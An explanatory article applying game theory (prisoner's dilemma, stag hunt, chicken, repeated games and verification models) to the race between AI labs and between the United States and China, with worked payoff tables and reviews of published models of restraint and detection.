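# The Prisoner's Dilemma in AI Development: Rivalry, Access Restrictions and Cooperation Between Labs and Nations

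## What is a prisoner's dilemma, and who plays it in AI development?

In a prisoner's dilemma, two parties would both be better off if both held back than if both pressed on, but each does better by pressing on, whatever the other does. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Writers on artificial intelligence use it to explain why the companies and countries building the most capable AI systems do not slow down, even when they say that slowing down would make everyone safer.

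Frontier labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that all three called for limits on their industry within hours of one another on 30 November 2026. None of them announced that it would stop building. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes a problem that closely fits the dilemma. The company says it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs keep to comparable standards, and that pausing training of its most capable models in September came at "a real competitive cost", though it gives no figure. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, calls the plan of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large firms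 can afford and startups cannot. If he is right, the labs are using the dilemma as a pretext for seeking an advantage.

### The game and its payoffs

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, devised the game in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the prison story to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. In the story, the police hold two suspects in separate rooms. Each can stay silent or betray the other. Betrayal shortens a suspect's sentence whatever the other does, so both betray, and both serve longer than if both had stayed silent.

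Game theorists call silence *cooperating* and betrayal *defecting*. A player's payoff is T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) when both cooperate, P (punishment) when both defect, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating against a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. In this example, T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the players are two labs that can each hold to an agreed pace or race ahead. Lab A's payoff comes first in each cell.

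| | Lab B holds to the pace | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds to the pace** | R, R = 2, 2 | S, T = 0, 3 |
| **Lab A races** | T, S = 3, 0 | P, P = 1, 1 |

If Lab B holds back, Lab A gets 2 by also holding back and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, which makes racing, or defection, the *dominant* choice. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, when both could have had 2. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves from which no player can gain by changing only their own move. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either lab could go from 2 to 3 by racing. Any four payoffs in the same order give the same result.

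Even an honest promise not to race does little in such a game, because A gains by racing whether or not it believes B's promise. Changing the payoffs can help, as can the prospect of facing the same rival again.

### Stag hunt, chicken and deadlock

People often use the term "prisoner's dilemma" for other games that have the same two moves but a different order of payoffs.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes the stag hunt, in which two hunters lose track of each other while pursuing a stag. Catching the stag takes both of them, but either could catch a hare alone. Each would rather share the stag than have a hare, but a hunter who keeps pursuing the stag while the other goes after hares gets nothing. Here R is greater than T, so a hunter has reason to defect only if he doubts that the other will cooperate. Good evidence that the other side is cooperating can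 therefore be enough to secure cooperation, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would only confirm that the other side could be exploited.

Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Mutual defection, where neither swerves, is the worst outcome for both, so a driver who is sure that the other will not swerve does best to swerve. The online text *Social Dilemmas* gives an everyday example, in which a busy parent would like somebody else to bring the refreshments for a school party but would rather bring all of them than have no party. Similarly, an AI lab that was certain a two-sided race would end in catastrophe would hold back even if its rival raced. A rival that knew this would have a reason to appear reckless.

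Deadlock is the simplest of the four games and the least hopeful for cooperation. Both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so an agreement to cooperate would offer no joint gain. If two governments each thought the dangers of AI were small and the benefits of speed were large, both would race willingly, and better inspectors or treaty language would not change that.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Equilibria | Obstacle to joint restraint |
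|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both defect | Each gains by breaking faith |
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | Both cooperate, or both defect | Doubt about the other |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One cooperates, the other defects | Each waits for the other to give way |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Both defect | Neither side wants it |

These games differ only in how players rank the outcomes, so a change in the ranking can turn one game into another. Bruns (2018) maps such changes. For example, a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt if players come to prefer joint restraint to cheating a partner who cooperates. People disagree about which ranking describes AI. In the two-country model in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), the ranking depends on whether the advantage of coming first outweighs the risk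 that rushing creates for everyone.

### What cooperating and defecting mean in AI

Abraham and colleagues give each country a choice between a "baseline" strategy and an "accelerated" one, which is faster and puts less weight on reducing risk. Actual labs have more options. A lab can train its models more slowly or with less compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. It can also delay a finished model's release to test it for longer, move staff from capability to safety work, or share findings with its competitors. OpenAI shared findings in a modest way when it published its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

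These measures serve different purposes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei calls for *pacing*, which means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting training or technical progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that delaying a release is not pacing by that definition, because the lab keeps building in private. The lab may also use the unreleased model to help develop the next one. Using AI systems to build more capable successors, which then speed up the next round, is called recursive self-improvement. Amodei's proposal to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop another would slow this process.

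Recursive self-improvement could make T very large. The Mint opinion column *Data-centre slowdown* describes a common belief that the first lab with a fully self-improving model will pull permanently ahead. The columnist doubts this and expects the lead to last a month or two before others catch up or overtake. The belief can drive a race even if it is mistaken, because labs act on the payoffs they expect.

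A lab can defect in more than one way. It may openly train faster than the agreed pace, in which case its rivals at least know what they face. It may appear to keep the pace while secretly running a larger training job. Or it may sign a pledge and drop it when keeping it becomes a disadvantage. Because labs can defect in secret, any proposal for joint restraint depends heavily on *verification*, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.

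A lab that runs ahead to set an example fits neither label, so a two-by-two table has no cell for it. Amodei defends a "Race to the Top", in which a lab adopts good safety practices and prompts its competitors to copy them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he concedes that this works better for a lab in the lead and that being in the lead accelerates the whole field. The blogger thezvi objects, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that such a lab draws others into both the race towards safety and the race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

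The game also depends on which restraint is proposed. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* sets Amodei's proposals beside a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligent AI. Amodei calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is a fear of being the lone cooperator. His other reasons are that AI has great benefits and that he believes people can build it safely, and these would still hold if every rival stopped. His stated preferences are therefore close to deadlock on a complete stop, but on a slower pace they are those of someone who wants joint restraint and fears being the only one to slow down.

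### Labs against labs, states against states

The game has two levels, which differ in who can enforce an agreement. Labs in one country live under the same legislature and courts. Suppose a law took two points from any lab that raced. In the table above, T would fall from 3 to 1 and P from 1 to −1, and holding to the pace would become the better move whatever the other lab did. This is the logic behind Amodei's remark, quoted by VandeHei and Allen, that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Labs might also reach agreements among themselves, though he says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

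States have no such authority above them to limit how they pursue their interests, a condition Oye (1985) calls "anarchy" in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. Oye argues that a state cannot guarantee it will keep its promises because it cannot hand over final control of its own conduct. A treaty between the United States and China can specify penalties, but only the two parties can impose them. Cooperation is still possible, and Oye examines which conditions favour it, starting with the payoffs.

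Many formal models treat a country as a single player. Abraham and colleagues do this and assume that governments guide their companies' pace, though their paper also describes several overlapping races among states, firms and researchers in practice. The assumption overstates the US government's influence in late 2026. VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, which left the speed of development largely to the companies.

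The rivalry between labs and the rivalry between nations reinforce each other. Labs say they cannot slow down because their country would fall behind. Anthropic, in a paper with two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, maintains that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Amodei puts a limit on pacing for the same reason, arguing that Chinese projects will pass American companies if those companies slow down by more than their lead. Governments, in turn, hesitate to slow the labs because they rely on them to stay ahead. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that at a congressional hearing in June 2026, members of both parties supported keeping the American lead. That lead is largely the work of a handful of private companies. The Chinese government may find it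 hard to tell an American company's haste from American policy.

The circle would be easier to break if someone could say how large a lead is large enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking this of people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before any slowdown, and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks the worry about China is more psychological than technical, and that without an answer "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against regulating the pace. Informal conversations are thin evidence of what officials would do, but these do show that much of the American case for delaying a slowdown depends on an unspecified number.

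### Denying the technology, or agreeing on limits

A state that fears losing can hold its rival back instead of speeding up its own work. An *access restriction* is any measure that keeps a rival from chips, chipmaking tools, models or know-how. Governments impose such restrictions legally through export controls. Chips are an obvious target because they supply compute. Model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, are another, because a thief who copies them effectively has the model without paying to train it. Distillation is harder to stop because it needs only a stronger model's outputs, which a rival uses to train its own model to copy some of the stronger model's ability. ChinaTalk treats distillation as one channel of what it calls "drafting", after the cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind the leader. Chinese labs can also reuse efficiency gains that American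 labs have already proven, buy similar training data more cheaply, or read what American researchers publish.

The alternative to denying a rival technology is to negotiate limits that bind both sides, but a state can try both at once. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he argues that a larger lead gives democracies room to slow down. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that China's commerce ministry had attacked his September essay, in which he urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Denial may give one side the lead it needs to slow down, but it may also convince the other side that an offer of joint limits is a way of making that lead permanent.

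## Does the AI race have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma?

A table with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 is a prisoner's dilemma by construction, but it leaves out the main reason for slowing AI development, which is that a race might end in catastrophe for both sides. Including that risk lowers the value of racing and can change the order of the payoffs. A lab or government that thinks catastrophe is unlikely and victory is very valuable faces a prisoner's dilemma. One that takes the danger more seriously usually faces a stag hunt, in which it would hold back if it were sure its rival would too.

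### A worked example with catastrophe included

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a catastrophe is worth 0 to both sides and joint restraint is worth 6 to each. If only one side races and no catastrophe follows, the racer gets 10 and the other side gets 1. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each gets 4. The chance of catastrophe is p1 when one side races and p2 when both do. Each expected payoff is the value of the outcome multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

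| | Side B holds back | Side B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Side A holds back** | 6, 6 | 1(1 − p1), 10(1 − p1) |
| **Side A races** | 10(1 − p1), 1(1 − p1) | 4(1 − p2), 4(1 − p2) |

Joint restraint carries no risk here, so R stays at 6 while a growing chance of catastrophe shrinks the other three payoffs.

| p1 | p2 | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
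| 0.2 | 0.3 | 8 | 6 | 2.8 | 0.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 6 | 1.6 | 0.5 | Stag hunt |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 7 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Chicken |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 5 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Restraint is dominant |

If its rival holds back, a side gains by racing only if 10(1 − p1) is more than 6, which requires p1 to be below 0.4. If its rival races, a side gains by racing too unless 4(1 − p2) is less than 1 − p1, meaning that the second racer cuts the chance of avoiding catastrophe to less than a quarter of what it was with one racer. The race is therefore a game of chicken, or a game in which restraint is dominant, only when p2 is very high. At moderate levels of risk, it is either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

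Which of the two it is depends on p1, the danger when only one side races. Raising p2, the danger when both race, makes a joint race worse for everyone but doesn't change the temptation to race alone. Evidence that even a lone racer would run a serious risk therefore does more to make an agreement stable than evidence that an all-out race would be disastrous.

The threshold of 0.4 also reflects the example's mild view of catastrophe, which it scores only one point below second place. Let W be a lone racer's gain relative to joint restraint if it wins, and D its loss relative to joint restraint if catastrophe strikes. Racing alone is worse than joint restraint when p1 > W/(W + D). Here W is 4 and D is 6, which gives 0.4. For someone who thinks D is nine times as large as W, the threshold is 10%, and at ninety-nine times it is 1%. On that view, even a fairly small chance of human extinction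 makes the race a stag hunt.

The value of coming second does not appear in this formula. A side that is sure its rival will hold back has no reason to fear coming second, so that fear cannot turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise the amount of trust that restraint requires. In the stag hunt row, a side that believes its rival will hold back with probability q expects 6q + 0.5(1 − q) from restraint and 5q + 1.6(1 − q) from racing. Restraint is better when q is above about 0.52. If second place were worth nothing, q would have to be above about 0.62.

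### When the two sides judge the risk differently

So far both sides have held the same estimates of p1 and p2. Suppose instead that A holds the estimates in the stag hunt row (0.5 and 0.6), while B is more confident and estimates 0.2 and 0.3. By B's estimates the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so B races whatever A does. A would hold back if B shared its estimates, but since B will race, A expects 0.5 from restraint and 1.6 from racing, so it races too. B's confidence is therefore enough to prevent cooperation, even though B itself expects only 2.8 when both race and 6 when both hold back.

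If A becomes more afraid and believes the figures in either of the last two rows, its best response to a racing rival is to hold back. A then avoids the joint race it feared most, but B races alone, expects a payoff of 8, and has no reason to slow down.

A may race because it suspects that B is confident, even if B is not. If A thinks there is an even chance that B will race regardless, its trust falls short of 0.52 and it races. If B is in fact worried and can follow A's reasoning, it will race too. Two sides that both prefer restraint can therefore race because neither knows that the other shares its fears. More developers make the problem worse. If each of five labs had an independent 20% chance of being a confident racer, the chance of at least one would be 67%.

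### Models in which somebody always wins

The formal study of AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, teams decide how much safety to give up for speed. According to Abraham and colleagues, that decision depends on the teams' research capability, the enmity between them and their uncertainty about one another. Knowing too much about a rival's progress can increase the danger, because teams are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level. Abraham and colleagues object that the model does not explain why teams invest in the race, and their own model starts with the decision to invest.

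In this model, exactly one of two countries will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most economically or militarily important tasks. The winner gets a payoff of A and the other country gets B. If both choose the baseline pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, below one half. Acceleration by either country also reduces both countries' payoffs by c, the shared risk of catastrophe.

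Two countries at the baseline pace can each expect (A + B)/2. A country that accelerates alone gets A with probability 1 − x and B with probability x, minus c. It gains by accelerating if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c, and the game is then a prisoner's dilemma. For example, if the slower country would keep a 20% chance of winning, the other gains by accelerating as long as c is less than 30% of the gap between first and second place. When c is larger, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

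Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic within their model, but this depends on their choice to make the loss c the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once one country has accelerated, both already bear c, and the second adds nothing to it by joining in. They acknowledge that two racers might be more dangerous than one. If joint acceleration caused a larger loss, c2, a country would gain from joining a racer only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) were more than c2 − c, so a large enough c2 would make chicken possible.

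Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go further than the 2016 model by letting catastrophe outweigh victory. In their model a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and catastrophe −C, with no upper limit on C. This W is the gap between winning and losing, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. In return, racing improves its odds of winning. The size of the improvement depends on σ, which they describe as uncertainty about the technology and which determines how reliably an edge in speed or capability decides the contest. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

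| W | σ | Chance of winning for a state that races against a restrained equal | C above which restraint is the best reply to restraint | C above which restraint is the best reply to racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 68% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 82% | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The two states are in a prisoner's dilemma when C is below both thresholds and in a stag hunt when C is between them. When C is above both, each state holds back regardless of what the other does. So even if the winner takes everything, a 15% risk of a catastrophe twice as bad as victory is good makes mutual restraint stable.

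Unequal capability complicates this, because a long lead can make the leader more willing to slow down and the laggard less willing. Suppose that W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states behave alike. The leader then holds back once C passes about 1.4, even if the laggard races, but the laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, even if the leader holds back. Between those values, the leader slows down and the laggard tries to overtake it.

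Roussel and colleagues call restraint a moratorium, but in their formulas one state still wins when both pause, so they are in effect modelling careful development, as Abraham and colleagues do. Under an agreement on pace, the contest continues, and a side can cheat to lower its chance of losing. Making second place more tolerable would therefore weaken the temptation to cheat. It would not weaken the temptation to break a real ban, because a side whose partner complied would already be safe from coming second.

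Roussel and colleagues also think a stable moratorium is becoming more plausible because concern about AI is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk in 2023. This is weak support because it shows only that many people are worried, while C depends on how the people in charge would weigh catastrophe against victory.

### Rivals that can watch each other

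In the games described so far, each side chooses once, without seeing what the other does. Abraham and colleagues also analyse a repeated version, in which countries choose again each round, and can respond to a rival's earlier acceleration, until one of them develops AGI. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, below the firms' maximum speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and this risk does not fall as the gap widens. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate, β, with its rival's.

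The outcome depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster that would make an endless race as bad as the actual, changing risk makes it. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), unconditional racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not. The reverse is true if it is above (1 − g)α, and both are equilibria between those values. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

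None of these ranges is a prisoner's dilemma. When the hazard is below the lower boundary, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so the game is a deadlock. In the middle range, both prefer pacing but can get stuck in a race, as in a stag hunt. Neither firm is tempted to cheat, because its rival would see any acceleration at once and respond before the cheater could build a lead. The temptation returns if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer new capabilities take to become visible, the harder pacing is to sustain, although a high enough hazard sustains it however long the delay.

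They also find that restraint can come too late. In the pacing equilibrium they construct, two evenly matched firms pause if their capability is slightly ahead of safety but race if it is far ahead, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and being exposed to disaster in the meantime.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms consider only the profits they would lose in a disaster. A firm whose owners also cared about the harm to everyone else would have more reason to pace its development. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but a government's aims are harder to reduce to profit.

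### Is the prize decisive?

In the worked example, the prize of 10 for racing alone assumes that the winner pulls far ahead and stays there. If the prize were 7, racing alone would no longer be worthwhile once p1 passed about 0.14. If it were less than 6, racing alone would not be worthwhile even without any risk.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the first country to build AGI would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough superiority to dominate all others. They suggest that this might take a very long lead. For example, a country at capability level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Long leads are also hard to keep, because rivals can copy a model through distillation or steal its weights. The paper cites a common estimate that AI companies' security in 2025 reached level two or three on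 a five-level scale, on which only level five would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state.

Recursive self-improvement could put one country far ahead before others had time to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems, in which case no country would hold the advantage. They accept that none of this is conclusive. A government that sees even a modest chance that a decisive advantage is possible may still consider the prize enormous.

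To show how these doubts affect the game, they begin with the payoffs that supporters of racing assume: 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for joint racing and 0 for holding back alone. They first lower the payoff for joint racing to 1 to reflect the danger of catastrophe, and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 to reflect doubts about the decisive advantage. They say that racing is then no longer dominant, but it still does as well as restraint against a rival who holds back and better against a rival who races. The game becomes a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, only when they raise the payoff for joint restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation.

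That last step is open to challenge, because the benefits depend on cooperation working, and the two sides dispute whether it can. But the conclusion would hold with a smaller increase, to any value above 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could also have counted some of the danger of catastrophe against the side that races alone. That would have lowered its payoff below 3 and produced a stag hunt without any bonus for cooperation.

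Falling behind is also less frightening if a country can catch up. Suppose the side left behind in the worked example got 3 instead of 1. Holding back against a racer would then be the better choice whenever a second racer cut the chance of avoiding catastrophe by more than a quarter. With p1 at 0.5, restraint would become dominant once p2 passed 0.625.

In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) give a different argument for seeing the AI race as a stag hunt. One country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it. For example, people in any country can download the open models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both countries could also gain from trade in AI and from preventing dangerous mistakes, so they have a reason to cooperate. This is a good argument about commercial AI, but it is less convincing about military power, where one country's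 advantage is another's disadvantage. Military power is also what worries the people who want to race.

### Does caution cost speed?

A prisoner's dilemma also requires that the careful side fall behind. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a slower country that kept an even chance of winning would have an x of 0.5. Accelerating would then gain nothing, and any shared harm would remove the temptation. They mention that a cautious country might lose little ground, because hasty development could cause minor accidents and a public backlash that stalls progress. The table of thresholds from Roussel and colleagues shows a similar effect. When racing raises a state's chance of winning to 68% instead of 82%, a much smaller C is enough for restraint.

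Supporters of racing argue that going slowly may not make AI much safer. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the argument, researchers learn how to control powerful systems by studying them, and advanced AI can itself do safety research, so slowing AI down would also slow safety work. In the worked example, joint restraint would then carry its own risk. If that risk were 30%, R would fall from 6 to 4.2, and racing alone would have a higher payoff than joint restraint until p1 reached 0.58. The comparison therefore depends on how much danger racing adds to the danger that would exist anyway.

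Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development moves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them. And some protections, such as legislation or an agreement between governments, take time however capable the AI is. These are good reasons to think that slowing down makes AI safer, but they do not show how much safer. Fudenberg and Koh avoid the question by assuming that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. If safety research did depend on frontier models, the case for pacing would be weaker than in their analysis.

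### The case that the dilemma is real

Someone can believe both that the race is a prisoner's dilemma and that AI is dangerous. They can accept a serious risk of catastrophe but argue that most of it will exist whatever their own country does, because other countries and companies will keep building. They can also argue that life under a hostile power with a decisive advantage might be almost as bad as catastrophe. If second place is worth nothing in the worked example, racing is the better response to a rival that races whenever p2 is below 1, so the game can no longer be chicken or one in which restraint is dominant. And if the proposal is to slow down without stopping, somebody still wins, so fear of losing adds to the temptation to cheat.

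A decision-maker may also not take into account all the harm that a catastrophe does. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that a firm can profit from deploying AI systems that nobody has properly checked while society bears the resulting risk. No firm could escape human extinction, but in a lesser disaster much of the damage would fall on other people. A firm that ignored their losses would have a smaller D, so it would keep racing at a higher level of risk.

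The weakest part of this case is the assumption that the rival will race whatever happens. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no opponent is certain to race, and they take no position on whether a country should race against one that was. A country that races gives its rival a reason to race too, so believing that a race is unavoidable can help cause one. Writing in 2025, they did not think an all-out race between governments had begun, citing relatively low government investment and researchers who still moved between countries.

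The strongest part of the argument is that one confident government or lab can be enough to start a race, even if it is wrong about the risk. The models leave this possibility largely unexamined. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks in the same way, and Roussel and colleagues only conjecture that unequal beliefs would matter. Evidence that racing is too dangerous even when the other side holds back could turn a dilemma based on beliefs into a stag hunt, but only if both sides accepted the evidence and each knew that the other had.

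## What could stop rivals from breaking an agreement?

Two sides that never share the same fears can still keep an agreement if each would lose more later by breaking it than it would gain now. A prisoner's dilemma played only once has no later rounds in which to lose anything. But labs and governments expect to face the same rivals with each new generation of models, so each can make its own restraint depend on the other's.

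### How repetition supports cooperation

The political scientist Robert Axelrod explored this idea with two computer tournaments, which he describes in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Entrants submitted programs that played the prisoner's dilemma against one another repeatedly. Anatol Rapoport's program, tit for tat, won both tournaments. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a single match, but it did well overall because it punished defection immediately, resumed cooperating as soon as the other player did, and so settled into cooperation with most of the other programs.

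Game theorists call the general result the *folk theorem*. If a game is repeated with no known end and the players care enough about the future, any outcome that is better for each of them than mutual defection can be an equilibrium, because each can threaten to stop cooperating. The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, since defecting in every round is also an equilibrium.

The harshest threat is permanent retaliation, in which both sides hold back until one defects and then both race for good. To see when it works, let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next period compared with this one. Let k be the *detection lag*, the number of periods between a breach and its discovery. A player who keeps the agreement gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A player who breaks it gets T for k periods and P from then on, which is worth [T(1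 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The top of the fraction is what a cheat gains per period before discovery, and the bottom is what the cheat loses per period once discovery ends the advantage. In the worked example without catastrophe, T was 10, R was 6 and P was 4, so the fraction is 0.67. The last column of this table shows a worse punishment, in which a renewed race is worth only 1.

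| Detection lag k | δ needed if P = 4 | δ needed if P = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 3 periods | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 6 periods | 0.93 | 0.87 |

With these numbers, cutting P from 4 to 1 helps exactly as much as halving the lag.

δ depends on both ordinary impatience and the chance that the contest will still be open next period. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 paper, the game ends with probability 0.2 after the fifth round and after each later round, so δ is 0.8. With the payoffs above and P at 4, this δ would support an agreement with a lag of one round but not two.

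The same reasoning limits how many months a breach can go undetected. Suppose a government cares about next year as much as this one, so that only the chance of the contest ending reduces δ. A six-month detection lag is then tolerable if the chance of the contest ending within a year is below about 56%. If that chance is 80%, breaches must be detected within about three months.

### Why AI strains the threat

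The calculation assumes that the injured side can always respond once it discovers a breach. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) questions this by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A country that launches a nuclear first strike has to fear a second strike from its victim's remaining weapons. In the paper's model, the first country to control AGI dominates its rival so completely that the rival cannot retaliate.

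Suppose a breach has a chance w of producing such a lead before anyone discovers it, and that the cheater then keeps getting T permanently. The condition becomes δ^k ≥ (T − R)/[(1 − w)(T − P)]. With the original payoffs and a six-period lag, a w of 0.2 raises the required δ from 0.93 to 0.97. If w is above one third, no amount of patience is enough. If a decisive lead is worth more than T, the threat fails at an even smaller w. But if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that such a lead would be hard to win, w might be close to zero for a lag of a few months.

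In the repeated game that Abraham and colleagues analyse, AGI arrives with a fixed probability in each round, and until then the countries earn interim returns on their investment in AI. If either country accelerates, both accelerate from the next round on. When AGI is very unlikely to arrive in any one round, the main condition for cooperation is that interim returns are higher when both countries go slowly than when both accelerate. That assumption is doubtful because customers pay for better models.

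Their formula is more encouraging if interim returns are the same at either speed. In the one-shot game, restraint was stable only if the shared risk c exceeded (0.5 − x)(A − B). In the repeated game, c has to exceed only that amount multiplied by the chance of AGI arriving in the current round. This threshold is a tenth of the one-shot threshold if the chance is 10%, and half if it is 50%, because a head start is useful only if AGI arrives before the other side responds. Abraham and colleagues assume that racing does not bring AGI sooner, so they probably understate the temptation to race.

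Recursive self-improvement would shorten the time available to respond to a breach. If AI systems made research three times as fast, a secret project could gain in two months what used to take six, and inspectors would have to find it three times as quickly to limit it to the same lead. In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), cooperation lasts only while detecting a breach and acting on it take no longer than a rival would need to catch up after a secret advance. As that catch-up time shrinks, the two countries need more intensive monitoring, until it costs more than they are willing to pay. Cheaper monitoring or a growing benefit from cooperation could offset this. The paper's national payoffs and monitoring costs are assumed rather than estimated, so its dates for when an agreement would fail are only illustrative.

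A different problem arises if both sides know which round is the last, because neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. Since both will defect in the last round regardless, the threat of doing so can't deter defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The problem is smaller in the AI race because nobody knows which generation of models would settle it. But if both sides could see a decisive generation approaching, the threat of retaliation would weaken as it drew near, and each would have a reason to defect first.

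An agreement is harder to sustain with more parties. The condition has to hold for every party, so the agreement's survival depends on the one that is least patient or hardest to monitor. Returning to racing also punishes the parties that complied, so they may hesitate to abandon a useful agreement over a breach by one small lab. A small lab that expects this is less deterred from breaking the agreement.

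### A model of quick and slow detection

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, combine the effects of detection and lead time in a single probability. They analyse agreements that rely on devices attached to AI chips, which could prove how the chips are used or block forbidden uses. Two powers each choose whether to keep the agreement or secretly break it, and once one discovers a breach, both race. The model has four parameters:

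- U(C) is the value of continued cooperation, which they set at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning a race and avoiding catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, which is worth 0 to both sides.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the first side to defect wins. It is near 0.5 for equal rivals if detection is quick, and higher if the defector can build a lead before discovery.

The agreement is stable if U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) is less than 1. For their main example, Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 because they assume that states want more power but value each gain less as their power grows. They set P(doom) at 0.1, based partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers. The median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and a race without coordination should be more dangerous than that estimate suggests. With these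 values, the agreement is stable if P(W|D) is below 0.74. If U(W) is 2 instead, the limit falls to 0.56.

They mistakenly write that the agreement is stable no matter how slow detection is if P(doom) is above 1/U(W), but their own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U(W). The correct threshold is 33% rather than 67% when U(W) is 1.5, and 75% rather than 25% when U(W) is 4. The printed formula would therefore greatly understate how high P(doom) must be to deter a side that values victory highly.

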